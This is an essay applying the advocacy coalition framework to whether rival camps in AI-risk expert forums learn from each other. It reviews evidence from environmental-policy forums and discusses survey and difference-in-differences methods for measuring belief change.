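# Learning between rival coalitions in expert forums on AI risk

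## What the advocacy coalition framework says about learning between rivals

The advocacy coalition framework is a theory of how people with opposed beliefs compete to shape public policy, and how policy changes as a result, usually over ten years or more. Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith, two American political scientists, created it in the 1980s. Scholars around the world have since applied, criticised and revised it, most recently in *The Advocacy Coalition Framework*, a collection edited by Jenkins-Smith and Weible (2025).

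Most of the theory is about conflict, but one part concerns when opponents learn from each other. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith thought this most likely in a prestigious forum governed by professional norms, when the conflict is moderate. AI risk is a fairly new subject for testing that prediction. Experts disagree about whether AI could cause mass death or escape human control, which harms deserve attention first, and how much governments should do. Since 2023, several panels, reports and organised debates have brought some of these experts together. Many of those meetings produced a joint document, but it is harder to find out whether anyone changed a belief because of something a rival said.

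### Subsystems, coalitions and tiers of belief

The framework's unit of study is the policy subsystem, which consists of a topic, a territory, and everyone who tries to influence policy on that topic there. Weible and Nohrstedt's chapter *The advocacy coalition framework* lists officials, companies, nonprofits, scientists, consultants and journalists among a subsystem's members. Earlier American research had concentrated on an "iron triangle" of legislative committees, interest groups and government agencies. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith wanted to include more kinds of participants, partly because they thought existing theories took too little account of scientific and technical information. Subsystems also nest and overlap. For example, AI policy in California is part of American AI policy, and both overlap with older disputes over civil rights, copyright and trade.

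The people in a subsystem have limited time and attention, so they rely on what they already believe and filter new information through it. The framework sorts these beliefs into three tiers. Deep core beliefs are general values that a person brings to any topic, such as how to weigh liberty against equality. Policy core beliefs are basic positions on one policy problem: how serious it is, what mainly causes it, whose welfare matters most, and who should act. Secondary beliefs are narrower and concern particular causes, facts or policy instruments.

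An advocacy coalition is a set of people from different organisations who share policy core beliefs and coordinate to act on them. Coordination may be strong, as when groups make and carry out a plan together, or weak, as when each adjusts its own behaviour towards a shared goal. Researchers usually find between one and five coalitions in a subsystem. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith expected the line-up of allies and opponents to stay much the same for a decade or so. They also expected members to give up secondary beliefs before admitting a weakness in a policy core belief.

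Another of the framework's hypotheses is that leaders of groups that exist for a cause have less freedom in the positions they express than leaders of groups that exist for a material interest. If this is right, a campaigner in an expert forum may find it harder to concede a point in public than an industry lobbyist does.

Members of rival coalitions also misjudge each other. The framework borrows from psychology the idea that people remember losses better than gains, so an advocate who has won three fights and lost three will tend to remember the opponent as winning more often. Each side also interprets the evidence through its own beliefs, so the other side's interpretation can easily look like bad faith. Sabatier and his colleagues called the result the "devil shift", the tendency to see opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. It helps hold a coalition together, because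 members who overestimate the threat also overestimate what they would lose by doing nothing, but it presumably also makes them worse at listening to their opponents.

Some participants, called policy brokers, stand partly outside the rivalry between coalitions. Their main concern is to limit conflict and find a workable solution. A broker might be a civil servant, a legislator or a scientist who chairs a panel. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith held that researchers have to identify brokers by what they do, whatever organisation they belong to. Brokers may learn before the coalitions do and then help them learn.

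### What counts as learning, and when to expect it

Policy-oriented learning is a lasting change in beliefs or intentions about policy that results from experience or new information. Because the change has to last, a concession that someone makes on a panel and drops a month later does not count. The definition covers tactics as well as substance, so an advocate who leaves a meeting with a better understanding of how to beat the other side has also learned under this definition.

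Cross-coalition learning is the part that a member of one coalition owes to exchange with a rival coalition. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith offered four hypotheses about when it is likely, and a fifth about what can happen without it. In the wording that Weible and Nohrstedt give, lightly paraphrased, they are:

1. The conflict hypothesis. Learning across belief systems is most likely at an intermediate level of informed conflict. Both coalitions need the technical resources to take part in the debate. The dispute must also set secondary beliefs on one side against core beliefs on the other, or set important secondary beliefs against each other.
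2. The forum hypothesis. Learning is most likely when there is a forum prestigious enough to force professionals from different coalitions to take part, and when professional norms dominate it.
3. The data hypothesis. Problems for which accepted quantitative data and theory exist are more conducive to learning than problems where data and theory are qualitative, subjective or missing.
4. The natural-systems hypothesis. Problems about natural systems are more conducive to learning than purely social or political ones. Many of the critical variables in nature are not themselves strategists, and controlled experiments are more feasible.
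5. The broker hypothesis. Technical information may leave the opposing coalition's views where they were and still affect policy, at least in the short run, by altering the views of brokers.

Researchers have tested the conflict and forum hypotheses far more than the last two, and with mixed results.

Under the conflict hypothesis, learning between coalitions rises with conflict up to a point and then falls, forming an inverted U. Weible and Nohrstedt call this relationship an inverted quadratic, which can be written as L = a + bC − cC², where L is the amount of cross-coalition learning, C is the level of conflict, and b and c are positive. Learning peaks at C = b/(2c). When conflict is low, each coalition has more pressing concerns and barely notices what the other has found. When conflict is high, each has so much to lose that its members spend their effort defending positions and refuting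 claims. At intermediate levels, members see the rival as enough of a threat to be worth hearing, but not so great a threat that listening feels like giving in.

Weible (2008), in *Expert-Based Information and Policy Subsystems*, compares three ideal types of subsystem to explain when rival coalitions learn from each other. In a unitary subsystem, a single coalition dominates and its experts agree, so there is no rival to learn from. In an adversarial subsystem, coalitions compete for control of government decisions and use expert knowledge against each other. Each coalition wants scientists for the legitimacy they bring, so scientists become central allies of one side and therefore central opponents of the other. Either side can also exploit uncertainty by stressing what nobody knows. Weible expects much learning between coalitions only in a collaborative subsystem, where they still disagree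 but have enough common ground to negotiate.

That comparison supports the inverted U less firmly than it seems to. Weible's collaborative subsystems have moderate conflict, but they also have venues that run on consensus and often have effective brokers. If rivals learn from each other there, any of these could be the reason. The hypothesis also doesn't specify how to measure conflict or the level at which learning peaks, so a defender can explain any failure to learn by saying afterwards that conflict must have been too high or too low. A case study that uses the hypothesis therefore needs evidence of how hostile the coalitions were that does not depend on whether they learned.

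The forum hypothesis raises the question of whom to let in. An open forum admits anyone with an interest, while a closed forum restricts entry. Professionalized forums rely on shared analytical training and norms, and restricting entry is one way to secure those. The idea is that a weak argument then hurts the speaker's reputation among professional peers, and that a rival's strong evidence is harder to dismiss as politics. Speakers in an open forum often have to consider an audience of allies and voters, who give them little credit for conceding a point.

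Openness still has advantages. The consensus-based venues in which Weible expects the most learning between coalitions have open participation rules, transparent decisions and face-to-face negotiation. A closed forum can become orderly and professional simply because the organiser left the rivals out. The clause about prestige matters for this reason. The forum is supposed to be prestigious enough that experts from opposing coalitions feel they have to attend. Without them, a panel may do excellent work, but its work can't show whether rivals learn from each other.

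The data hypothesis depends on analytical tractability, the degree to which accepted data, theory and methods can settle a question. Weible argues that a problem's tractability depends mostly on the state of theory and method at the time, so he refers instead to analytic compatibility, the degree to which the experts in a subsystem share theories and methods. This change is helpful for AI. A machine-learning researcher who measures what models can do and a sociologist who studies how police forces use them may fail to persuade each other, even if both of their questions have answers, because neither has much practice in judging the other's evidence.

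Weible also gives a reason to expect only modest effects from any single meeting or report. Drawing on the sociologist Carol Weiss, he compares the effect of research on beliefs to sedimentation, in that one study rarely changes anyone's mind much, but beliefs shift as studies accumulate. Researchers using the framework usually observe change over a decade or more, and the AI forums are much younger than that.

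### The camps in AI policy

Descriptions of AI policy tend to feature four camps. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) distinguished three of these camps by analysing manifesto-style texts. The catastrophic-risk camp prioritises preventing AI disasters on the scale of mass death or loss of human control, and worries most about artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work). The AI ethics camp is most concerned with harms AI already causes, such as discrimination, surveillance and concentrated corporate power, and traces them to existing inequality. Accelerationists see AI as a transformative force and want it developed faster. UnHerd (2025) described Silicon Valley accelerationists as one of the factions then shaping the Trump administration's AI policy. The fourth camp regards AI as a "normal technology", a phrase associated with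 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. According to Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance*, this camp sees AI as transformative in the way electricity and the internet were, at a pace that society and governments can influence. Its members find bias, fraud and corporate concentration more pressing than hypothetical superintelligence, and favour consumer protection, audits of hiring software and antitrust law. Much of this programme would also suit the AI ethics camp.

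Scholars disagree about whether these camps are yet stable coalitions in the framework's sense. One reason for doubt is that AI may still be what Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, call a nascent subsystem. They list three signs: the issue is new or newly framed, there is little or no policy on it so far, and it is unclear which level of government should deal with it. They expect beliefs in such a subsystem to be fluid and fragmented. People who share policy core beliefs may disagree on instruments, and may coordinate as much with those who think differently as with those who think alike. They may form a "coalition of convenience" around a common opponent or a material interest.

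AI policy fitted this description well in its early years. *How new issues become polarized* combined a survey of legislators with case studies and found broad bipartisan support for AI policy, even for some seemingly controversial kinds of regulation. The study attributes this support to the issue having no subsystem of its own, no partisan cues and no settled coalitions. AI policy fits the description less well now that the European Union has its AI Act and New York City has a law on bias audits in hiring. But Americans are still fighting over whether federal law should override state laws on AI, and Ingold and colleagues list this kind of question as unclear in a young subsystem. They treat maturity as a matter of degree, and by the signs they list, AI policy seems to be somewhere in the middle.

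The fight over federal preemption of state law offers evidence in both directions. Leicht observes in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making* that nobody who cared about any of AI's harms wanted broad preemption with nothing in return, so they could all unite to defeat it. That sounds like an alliance of convenience between people with different policy core beliefs. Yet in *The Flood*, Leicht says that prominent AI safety groups forcefully rejected a later draft that offered them real gains on safety in exchange for preemption. We would expect several groups to react similarly at once if the catastrophic-risk camp had become a coalition with at least weak coordination, but they could also have reached the same view separately.

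The number of coalitions is also in doubt. *The dynamics of AI policymaking in the US*, which Maya M. Müller-Perron co-wrote, applies the framework to the Biden years and identifies only two: "innovation regulationists", who want minimal regulation, and "ethical regulationists", who want stricter controls. Under that division, the catastrophic-risk and AI ethics camps would mostly belong to the same coalition, since both generally want more control over AI companies than the companies would choose. A catastrophic-risk researcher who learns something from an AI ethics scholar would then be learning from an ally, which is the ordinary and easy kind of learning under the framework. Treating the four camps as separate coalitions is therefore an assumption, which is reasonable when the dispute is about which danger is most serious but weaker when it is about whether to regulate at all.

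### Sorting AI beliefs into tiers

The framework predicts different behaviour for different tiers of belief, so it matters which tier each belief about AI is assigned to. Ingold and colleagues did this kind of sorting when they surveyed organisations involved in three young Swiss policy issues: fracking, food waste and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs. They treated the priority each organisation gave to broad aims, such as public health or economic efficiency, as policy core beliefs, and its views on specific instruments, 17 of them in the case of food waste, as secondary beliefs. A similar sorting of some sample beliefs about AI might look like this.

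| Sample belief | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technological progress nearly always benefits humanity in the end | Deep core | A general outlook that applies to any technology |
| There is a 10% chance that AI causes a catastrophe on the scale of mass death | Policy core | States how serious the problem is |
| People whom AI already harms should come first in AI policy | Policy core | States whose welfare matters most |
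| Governments, rather than companies, should decide whether the most powerful models go on sale | Policy core | States who should act |
| AI will be able to run a large research project without human help by 2028 | Secondary | Forecasts one capability |
| Current safety tests miss many dangerous abilities | Secondary | Concerns one factual question |
| Developers should have to hire outside auditors | Secondary | Concerns one instrument |

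The row most open to argument is the probability of catastrophe. The framework sorts beliefs by how much of the policy problem they cover, not by whether they are factual, so this probability need not be classed with the capability forecast a few rows further down, even though both are numerical estimates about matters of fact. Standard definitions of the policy core explicitly include a person's assessment of how serious the problem is, and for the catastrophic-risk camp the probability of catastrophe comes very close to being that assessment. Moving from 20% to one in a million would remove a member's main reason for belonging to the camp, unlike a change of mind about outside auditors.

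Changing an estimate of the probability of catastrophe from 20% to 18% would hardly alter anyone's view of how serious the problem is, so only a large change should count as a change in the policy core, and the framework doesn't specify how large. The estimate also depends on narrower beliefs. To take invented numbers, suppose a researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that AI surpasses human experts in most fields by 2035, a 25% chance that developers then lose control of it, and a 50% chance that loss of control ends in catastrophe. Multiplied together, these give 10%. If a sceptic persuades her that the first figure should be 40%, the result falls to 5%. But she could also decide that developers are twice as likely to lose control as she had thought, which would bring it back to 10%. If Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith are right about how people protect their policy core beliefs, this kind of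 adjustment should be common. Ingold and colleagues would add that people's core and secondary beliefs may not be closely connected in a young subsystem, and they acknowledge that researchers often struggle to draw the boundary between tiers.

Whether a belief is classified as policy core or secondary determines what counts as a test of the theory. Imagine that a sceptic and a worried expert debate for two months, come to agree on when AI will reach some capability, and each finish with the same probability of catastrophe they began with. If that probability is a policy core belief, the framework predicts this result, since the secondary belief changed and the core one did not. If it is a secondary belief, the debate failed to shift something that a moderate, well-informed exchange should have shifted. Had both probabilities moved a long way and stayed there, the result would be unexpected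 under the first classification and routine under the second.

Sorting beliefs into core and secondary also affects which debates are fair tests. The conflict hypothesis predicts learning only where the debate concerns secondary beliefs on at least one side. Two camps arguing about whether AI is likely to kill everyone are disputing core beliefs, and the framework predicts that neither would learn much, even in a distinguished venue. A debate about what a particular safety test can detect is a better trial of the hypothesis. Researchers also have to sort the beliefs before they know the results. Otherwise they can too easily label the beliefs that changed as secondary and the rest as core, so that no result could count against the theory.

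## What tests in environmental policy have found

Most tests of these hypotheses come from disputes over natural resources, such as water, forests, fish farms and shale gas. If the natural-systems hypothesis is right, coalitions learn more easily in such disputes. The rates of belief change that researchers have found may therefore be too high to expect in a dispute as social and political as the one over AI.

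Forum participants may gain knowledge, for example about the law or what opponents need. They may also strengthen or change a belief they already held. Researchers have called each of these outcomes "learning", so a study with a high rate of learning may have measured only gains in knowledge.

### Gaining knowledge

To get rival water users to plan together, Colorado set up nine regional roundtables and a statewide committee under a 2005 law. More than 300 people representing farms, cities and the environment took part. In 2013 the governor ordered the state's first water plan, and the roundtables supplied much of its content. For *Linking Policy-Oriented Learning to Policy Change in Collaborative Environmental Governance Processes*, Koebele (2017) carried out 40 interviews and then surveyed the 341 members, of whom 111 responded. One interviewee thought both sides had become slightly more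 realistic: developers had seen that a water project would not advance until it dealt with environmental concerns, and environmentalists had seen that they might not be able to protect every mile of every stream.

To measure learning, Koebele asked members whether they now better understood water as a resource, water law, other people's needs and what was politically feasible, and whether they felt better prepared for similar processes. The average score was 6.2 out of 10. These are all gains in knowledge or skill, so a member could have scored 10 without changing her views on water policy.

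Members reported more learning when their group decided by consensus, met face to face, welcomed different kinds of information and left time to discuss it. These four features were so closely correlated that Koebele combined them into one score, so her results can't show which of them matters. Members' general liking for collaboration predicted learning at least as well as the combined score did, and the full model explained only about a fifth of the variation between members. People who like this kind of process may also be more willing to say they learned from it. Koebele suggests that the framework's hypotheses may be too specific, and that a forum may only need to be collaborative enough overall, however it achieves that.

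People have to hear from their rivals before they can learn from them. In *On the acoustics of policy learning*, Malkamaki, Wagner and colleagues (2021) studied who exchanged information with whom in South African tree plantation policy. Using a statistical model to estimate what made exchange between two participants more likely, they found that shared beliefs were an important factor. This pattern is called an echo chamber, and participants' reputations for influence probably made it stronger. Two participants were also more likely to exchange information the more forums they both attended. But Malkamaki and colleagues concluded that attending the same forums may not break up echo chambers when these are strong and many forums are polarised. Some of the link between forums and exchange could also run the other way, since people who already talk to each other may join the same forums.

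### Changing a belief

The best-known evidence that forums change beliefs comes from marine aquaculture, the farming of fish and shellfish at sea, which is controversial in the United States. For *Fostering Learning through Collaboration* (2014), Leach, Weible and colleagues surveyed 121 participants in 10 partnerships where officials and people from outside government worked on aquaculture policy or research. Depending on the measure, between 56% and 87% had gained knowledge or changed a belief. Participants gained more knowledge when they found the process fair and the other members trustworthy, and when the membership was diverse.

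Leach and colleagues unexpectedly found that participants gained more knowledge when the science was uncertain and when they had less technical competence. The finding about competence may just mean that people who know less have more to learn. The finding about uncertainty is harder to reconcile with the data hypothesis, which associates learning with accepted data and theory, although that hypothesis is about learning between rivals, not knowledge in general. Participants who gained knowledge were also more likely to change an opinion, which counts against the view that new information mainly strengthens existing beliefs.

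Vince (2010), in *Learning and Belief Change in a Collaborative Policy Subsystem*, gives more detail on nine partnerships from the same project. He recorded a change of belief if participants said they had changed their opinion on any scientific or policy issue in aquaculture, at least partly because of the partnership. Of the 110 respondents, 61 (55%) reported such a change. The share ranged from 30% in a Florida group on net pens to 78% in Maryland's coordinating council, but each of those groups had a dozen respondents or fewer. The measure is also generous, because a new opinion on one technical point was enough.

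Vince also compared partnerships that included environmental critics of the industry with partnerships that did not, which is the closest the project came to testing whether the presence of rivals changes beliefs. In partnerships with critics, 57% of respondents changed an opinion, compared with 53% in those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. After he controlled for other factors, the presence of critics was associated with greater gains in knowledge, so critics may have taught other members something without changing many of their opinions. Only two factors were strongly linked to both knowledge and belief change. One was good facilitation, meaning fair treatment, civil discussion and a respected person who could mediate. The other was a sense of stalemate, meaning members felt that any solution had to satisfy everyone and that progress would stall for years if the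 group broke up.

Vince also tried to test the effect of conflict, measuring it by how far a partnership's members disagreed on general questions about nature, such as whether plants and animals exist mainly for people to use. Partnerships with more disagreement showed less learning and less belief change. But nine partnerships were too few to separate conflict from other differences between them, and Vince judged the model flawed and dropped the measure. Even with more partnerships, the model could not have detected an inverted U, because it could only fit a steady rise or fall in learning as conflict increased.

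Nedergaard (2009), in *Policy Learning Processes in International Committees*, tested more of the framework at once. He surveyed the committees of the Nordic Council of Ministers, where civil servants and some independent experts from the Nordic countries compare their experience of policy. Of 754 members, 398 answered at least part of the questionnaire. He measured learning by whether a committee reached agreement after disagreeing, and separately by whether individual members changed what they recommended to their own governments.

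Nedergaard confirmed none of his hypotheses as first stated, though he kept most in a revised form. Prestigious committees had more individual learning. Committees that ran on professional norms or had a neutral chair were more successful at reaching agreement. The two halves of the forum hypothesis, prestige and professional norms, therefore each had some support, but for different outcomes. Agreement is the weaker evidence of learning, because members may give way to end a meeting or all settle on the position that one of them held from the start.

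He rejected the hypothesis that learning is more likely when two coalitions confront each other, and advised organisers to keep committees from splitting into coalitions. This result counts against the framework, but his version of the hypothesis left out the requirement that conflict be intermediate. These committees also exist for voluntary exchange between friendly governments, so any rivalry in them was presumably mild. He also found that committees did better when their members acted from a sense of purpose than when they acted from material interests. The framework predicts that people who speak for a cause will be less flexible, though few civil servants face the pressures that campaigners do.

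### Keeping or reinforcing beliefs in a heated dispute

Colorado's dispute over fracking, which releases oil and gas by forcing fluid into rock, has been much more hostile. *When does science persuade (or not persuade) in high‐conflict policy contexts?* (Heikkila, Weible and Gerlak, 2020) used surveys from 2015 and 2017 to examine how people involved in the dispute responded to scientific information. The 2017 survey went to 551 people in government, industry, nonprofits, universities and the media. Most people kept their positions or held them more firmly. Whether someone changed position depended on how risky they thought oil and gas development was, how contentious they thought the issue was, whom they dealt with, and how much experience they had with science.

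Heikkila and colleagues found little change under high conflict, as the conflict hypothesis predicts. But they studied one heated dispute without a calmer one for comparison, so this stability could be normal for people involved in policy. It may also depend partly on who takes part. In *The Effect of Organizational Affiliation On Learning As Policy Belief Change*, Pattison (2013) used a survey of 272 people in Colorado's climate and energy policy and set out to test whether those with more extreme beliefs report more reinforcement. Research on individual learning has since supported that idea. If it holds generally, reinforcement will probably be more common in forums that invite each camp's most committed advocates than in those that invite its moderates.

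*Understanding a Period of Policy Change* (2014) uses interviews and documents published by the organisations involved to examine a Colorado rule that made companies disclose the chemicals they use in fracking. Industry and environmental groups disagreed about fracking itself and cast each other as villains, but their beliefs about disclosure partly converged. The framework predicts this, since beliefs about an instrument such as disclosure are secondary. However, organisations choose what to put in public documents, and the rule came out of a negotiated agreement, so some of the convergence may have been strategic positioning. This means endorsing a statement for its political effect without changing one's beliefs.

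### When policy core beliefs changed

Two studies found changes even in policy core beliefs, which are supposed to be the stable ones. Lange (2016), in *Policy-Oriented Learning Among National Forest Stakeholders in the Pacific Northwest*, interviewed 20 people long involved in the region's national forests about how their beliefs had changed since 1994, when the government adopted a plan meant to settle a long fight over logging. Some prioritized preserving forests, some timber, and some letting agencies manage the forests by scientific expertise. Sixteen had revised at least one policy belief. Lange's percentages imply that 14 had revised a secondary belief, seven a policy core belief, and five both.

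Secondary beliefs changed twice as often, which fits the framework. But seven out of 20 is a lot for beliefs that should rarely change, even over two decades. The sample is small, and people may misremember what they believed 20 years earlier. Lange also found that scientific information had not been a major influence. Most interviewees attributed their changes to resolving conflicts, seeing the policy carried out, and observing environmental or social conditions. Resolving conflicts can involve learning from a rival, but the other two need not.

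The second study comes from health policy. *Advocacy coalitions and pharmacy policy in Denmark* (Larsen, Vrangbæk and Traulsen, 2006) uses documents and interviews to follow a reform of Danish medicine distribution from 1996 to 2001. One coalition wanted state control of pharmacies, and the other wanted full liberalisation. Over those five years, the people involved generally moved from favouring a market reform towards opposing one. This was a shift in policy core beliefs, because it concerned who should run the sector, and it took half the decade that the framework usually allows for such changes.

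Larsen and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that as the discussion became more specific, technical matters began to influence people who had supported liberalisation in general terms. The second is that established norms led politicians to take pharmacists' concerns seriously, which legitimised a solution that left most of the regulation in place. Both are compatible with learning from rivals, but the second is also compatible with politicians giving way to a well-organised profession. It is hard to tell from documents and interviews which of these happened.

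### Why the results are mixed

Koebele called the evidence for the learning hypotheses mixed. Gerlak, Heikkila and Weible wrote in *Learning About Learning in Contested Policy Contexts* that the framework's research on learning had stagnated. One reason is that researchers have called very different groups forums. A Nordic committee of civil servants, a roundtable of Colorado water users and a partnership of fish farmers and regulators have little in common except regular meetings. Some of the aquaculture partnerships included no environmental critics. Only Nedergaard tested prestige and professional norms, and he did so in committees whose members mostly weren't opponents.

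The conflict hypothesis has no better support, because researchers have rarely measured conflict, and not in a consistent way. Vince measured differences in values, which are not the same as hostility. The Colorado researchers measured how contentious each person thought the issue was. Lange treated the forest dispute she studied as a case of intermediate conflict. Testing for an inverted U would require measuring conflict the same way across many forums, from calm to bitter, which none of these studies did.

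Few researchers have followed the same people over time. Vince, Koebele and Nedergaard each relied on a single survey in which participants reported their own learning, so they could not check whether a change lasted. Gronow, Satoh and Ylä-Anttila, in *The conditions for policy-oriented learning*, propose a better design for Finnish climate policy. They use two rounds of data on the main organisations to see whether the beliefs of pairs of organisations moved closer together or further apart. They also separate communication within a coalition from communication between coalitions, which they say earlier studies tended to mix up. This distinction is important here because a survey may record learning in a forum when a fish farmer has changed her mind after talking to another fish farmer, which isn't cross-coalition learning.

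### How much belief change to expect

These studies suggest that most participants in a well-run forum will say they understand the subject or their opponents better. In a forum that lasts for years, perhaps half will change at least one narrow opinion. Probably far fewer will do so because of a rival, because the presence of critics made little difference in the aquaculture partnerships. In a heated dispute, people will most likely keep their positions or hold them more firmly.

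Changes in policy core beliefs should be much rarer. If seven of Lange's 20 interviewees changed one over about 20 years, at a steady rate, then roughly 2% of people change one each year. In a group of 50 experts who meet for a year, that would be about one person. The Danish case shows that a faster shift is possible, but Larsen and colleagues chose it because it involved an actively contested reform, so it would be unwise to treat it as typical. Experts on AI may also change their minds faster than people in forestry, because AI changes faster. But much of that change would come from watching new systems, so a change of belief during an AI forum would be weak evidence that a rival had caused it.

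## How to tell whether a forum participant changed a belief

To show that an expert learned from a rival, a researcher needs to know what the expert believed before and after they met. The researcher also needs some reason to think that the change lasted and that the rival caused it. The studies of fish farming, Colorado water and the Nordic committees mostly relied on what participants said about this at the end.

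### Asking participants afterwards

Participants may overstate or understate how much they learned. They may overstate it because saying that you learned nothing from years of meetings sounds arrogant. Koebele noticed that her respondents' answers were heavily skewed towards agreement, and suspected that some were giving the answer that seemed most admirable.

People may also fail to notice that they have changed their minds. Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, asked American undergraduates whether spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Between 7 and 11 weeks later, 128 of them read a one-sided article about spanking, stated their current belief, and tried to recall their original answer. Beliefs were scored on a nine-point scale, where low numbers meant firm support for the student's original side. Students who read an article against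 their view moved from an average of 2.23 to 4.02, but they recalled having started at 3.58, so they remembered only about a quarter of the change. A second experiment gave almost the same result.

Wolfe and Williams also describe a 1973 experiment that was more like a forum. Goethals and Reckman put high-school students who agreed about bussing for racial integration into small groups, each with a confederate who argued the opposite. The students shifted towards the confederate's position, and then remembered their original attitudes as closer to their new ones than they had been. Experts on AI may be less likely than students to make this mistake, since many have published their views and can look them up. Still, an expert who says a forum didn't change her mind could be wrong. Nedergaard acknowledged that his committee members might be unaware of having learned or unwilling to admit it.

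Later accounts are more useful for finding out why a belief changed. When Koebele analysed her second round of interviews, she separated passages about learning within a coalition from those about learning across coalitions. Researchers can't make that distinction from a survey that only records beliefs.

### Asking the same question before and after

Surveying the same people before and after a forum avoids relying on their memory of what they used to believe. Asking for probabilities can also reveal small changes, and researchers can eventually check some of the forecasts against events. The organisers of an eight-week debate between AI sceptics and worried experts in 2023 used forecasts this way. But one person's forecasts are noisy. Someone who says 10% in March and 15% in June may have heard a good argument, or may just have picked a different number. Collecting several rounds of forecasts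 makes it easier to tell which happened.

Participants should report their beliefs privately, since they may agree with a rival in the room out of politeness or because the rival is eminent. The Delphi method, which researchers have used for AI forecasting, deals with this by having experts respond to each other anonymously over several rounds. Anonymity weakens a test of the forum hypothesis, though, because the hypothesis relies partly on experts caring what their peers think of their arguments. A reasonable compromise is to hold the debate openly and collect the beliefs in private.

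Researchers should also ask participants again some months later. People can drift back to an old belief as they forget what persuaded them, and only lasting changes count as learning under the framework.

Repeated surveys are better evidence of changed beliefs when the same people answer each time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that surveys of AI researchers gave a median date for human-level AI of 2061 in a 2018 publication and 2047 in a 2023 survey. It leaves open whether the shift was a response to progress or reflected the field's old habit of expecting such AI in 15 to 25 years. The two surveys also had largely different respondents, so the median could have moved further than any individual's forecast did.

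Economists have the same problem with the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, whose members join, leave and skip rounds. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) points out that the combined inflation forecast can change as a result, even without new information. Suppose five members of a hypothetical AI panel put the probability of catastrophe at 20% and five put it at 2%, for an average of 11%. If two experts who also say 20% replace two of the sceptics, the average rises to 14.6% although nobody has changed their mind.

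### Reading what participants write

If nobody ran a survey, researchers have to work from documents. The simplest approach is to compare what a person wrote before the forum with what she wrote after it, since these texts have dates and don't depend on memory. But *Actors in Multi-Sector Transitions* (2023), which analyses the German debate on hydrogen, notes that people who speak publicly often want to win support for a policy or influence what seems legitimate. An expert might therefore endorse a statement she privately doubts, or privately accept a rival's point and never mention it because her allies would object. Written evidence is most convincing when the writer concedes a specific point to her own disadvantage, names the argument that led her to concede it, and repeats the concession later when addressing her own side.

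Comparing successive editions of a report is harder, because a joint text usually doesn't record who wanted which sentence. A warning may become stronger because the authors changed their minds, because new evidence came out, because a government withdrew an objection, or because different people wrote it. *Capturing Dynamics in Online Public Discourse* (2023) accounts for turnover by dividing the change in Reddit users' overall stance on universal basic income into changes within groups of users and changes in how much each group contributed. Changes within groups mattered more, but changes in who was speaking also had a significant effect. A researcher could similarly compare the authors who worked on both editions of a report with those who joined or left, if their individual views are on record.

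In discourse network analysis, researchers study a whole debate by recording who made each claim in newspapers or other documents, and whether that person or organisation supported or opposed a particular action. They then link actors who take the same position on the same claims, and call the resulting clusters discourse coalitions. *Between welcome culture and border fence* (2021) describes a dataset for this purpose, drawn from German newspaper reports on the refugee crisis. Researchers could compare a network from the year before an AI forum with one from the year after to see whether members of rival camps had begun to support the same proposals.

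This method can cover far more people than interviews, and it doesn't require their cooperation. However, it records only public statements that the chosen sources print. A new link between two camps could come from learning, a tactical alliance, or a new bill that both dislike. Claims about what should be done are also a poor guide to beliefs about facts, such as how well safety tests work.

### Separating the forum from outside events

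Experts on AI change their minds without attending forums. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, reports on a panel that answers regular surveys. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, the panel's AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record) predicted how much AI would affect society by 2040. They used a scale on which electricity scores 8 and the rise of humans scores 10. Among the 264 who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some people's predictions changed more, with 15% of the 264 moving up and 11% moving down by more than a point. If these people had attended a forum during those nine months, it would have been easy to attribute the changes to the forum.

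The remedy is to ask similar people outside the forum the same questions at the same times. Researchers then subtract the outsiders' average change from the participants' average change, which is called a difference-in-differences:

effect of the forum = (participants after − participants before) − (outsiders after − outsiders before)

The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty sceptics and twenty worried experts join a forum for a year, and the organisers find twenty more of each who don't join. Everyone estimates the probability that by 2030 AI will be able to run a large research project without human help. Halfway through the year, a company releases an impressive new model.

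| Group (invented numbers) | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics in the forum | 20% | 35% | +15 |
| Sceptics outside | 22% | 32% | +10 |
| Worried experts in the forum | 70% | 72% | +2 |
| Worried experts outside | 70% | 78% | +8 |

Sceptics in the forum rose by 15 points, but sceptics outside it rose by 10, so the forum accounts for only 5 of the 15. The worried experts in the forum rose by 2 points and would probably have risen by 8 without it, so the forum's effect on them was −6 points. The forum therefore moved each camp towards the other. If we looked only at participants, we would wrongly conclude that the sceptics learned a lot and the worried experts almost nothing. Averaging the two camps together would also have hidden the forum's effect, since +5 and −6 nearly cancel out.

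The calculation assumes that, without the forum, participants would have changed as much as the outsiders did. This could be false if, say, open-minded people are more likely to accept an invitation. The outsiders might also read the forum's report, which would make the forum's effect look smaller. With groups this small, chance also affects the results. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 15 points, the standard error of each difference is √(15²/20 + 15²/20), or about 4.7 points, so neither effect would be statistically distinguishable from zero.

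Researchers have used this design in forums on AI for the general public. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes a weekend of online discussions in October 2023 about how chatbots should behave, with 1,545 participants from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. A comparison group of 1,108 people only answered the surveys. American participants became less willing to let chatbots use past conversations without telling the user, and their average rating fell by 0.97 points. The American comparison group's rating also fell, by 0.37 points, so the forum accounts for 0.60 points of the drop. Without a comparison group, the study would have overestimated the forum's effect by about 60%.

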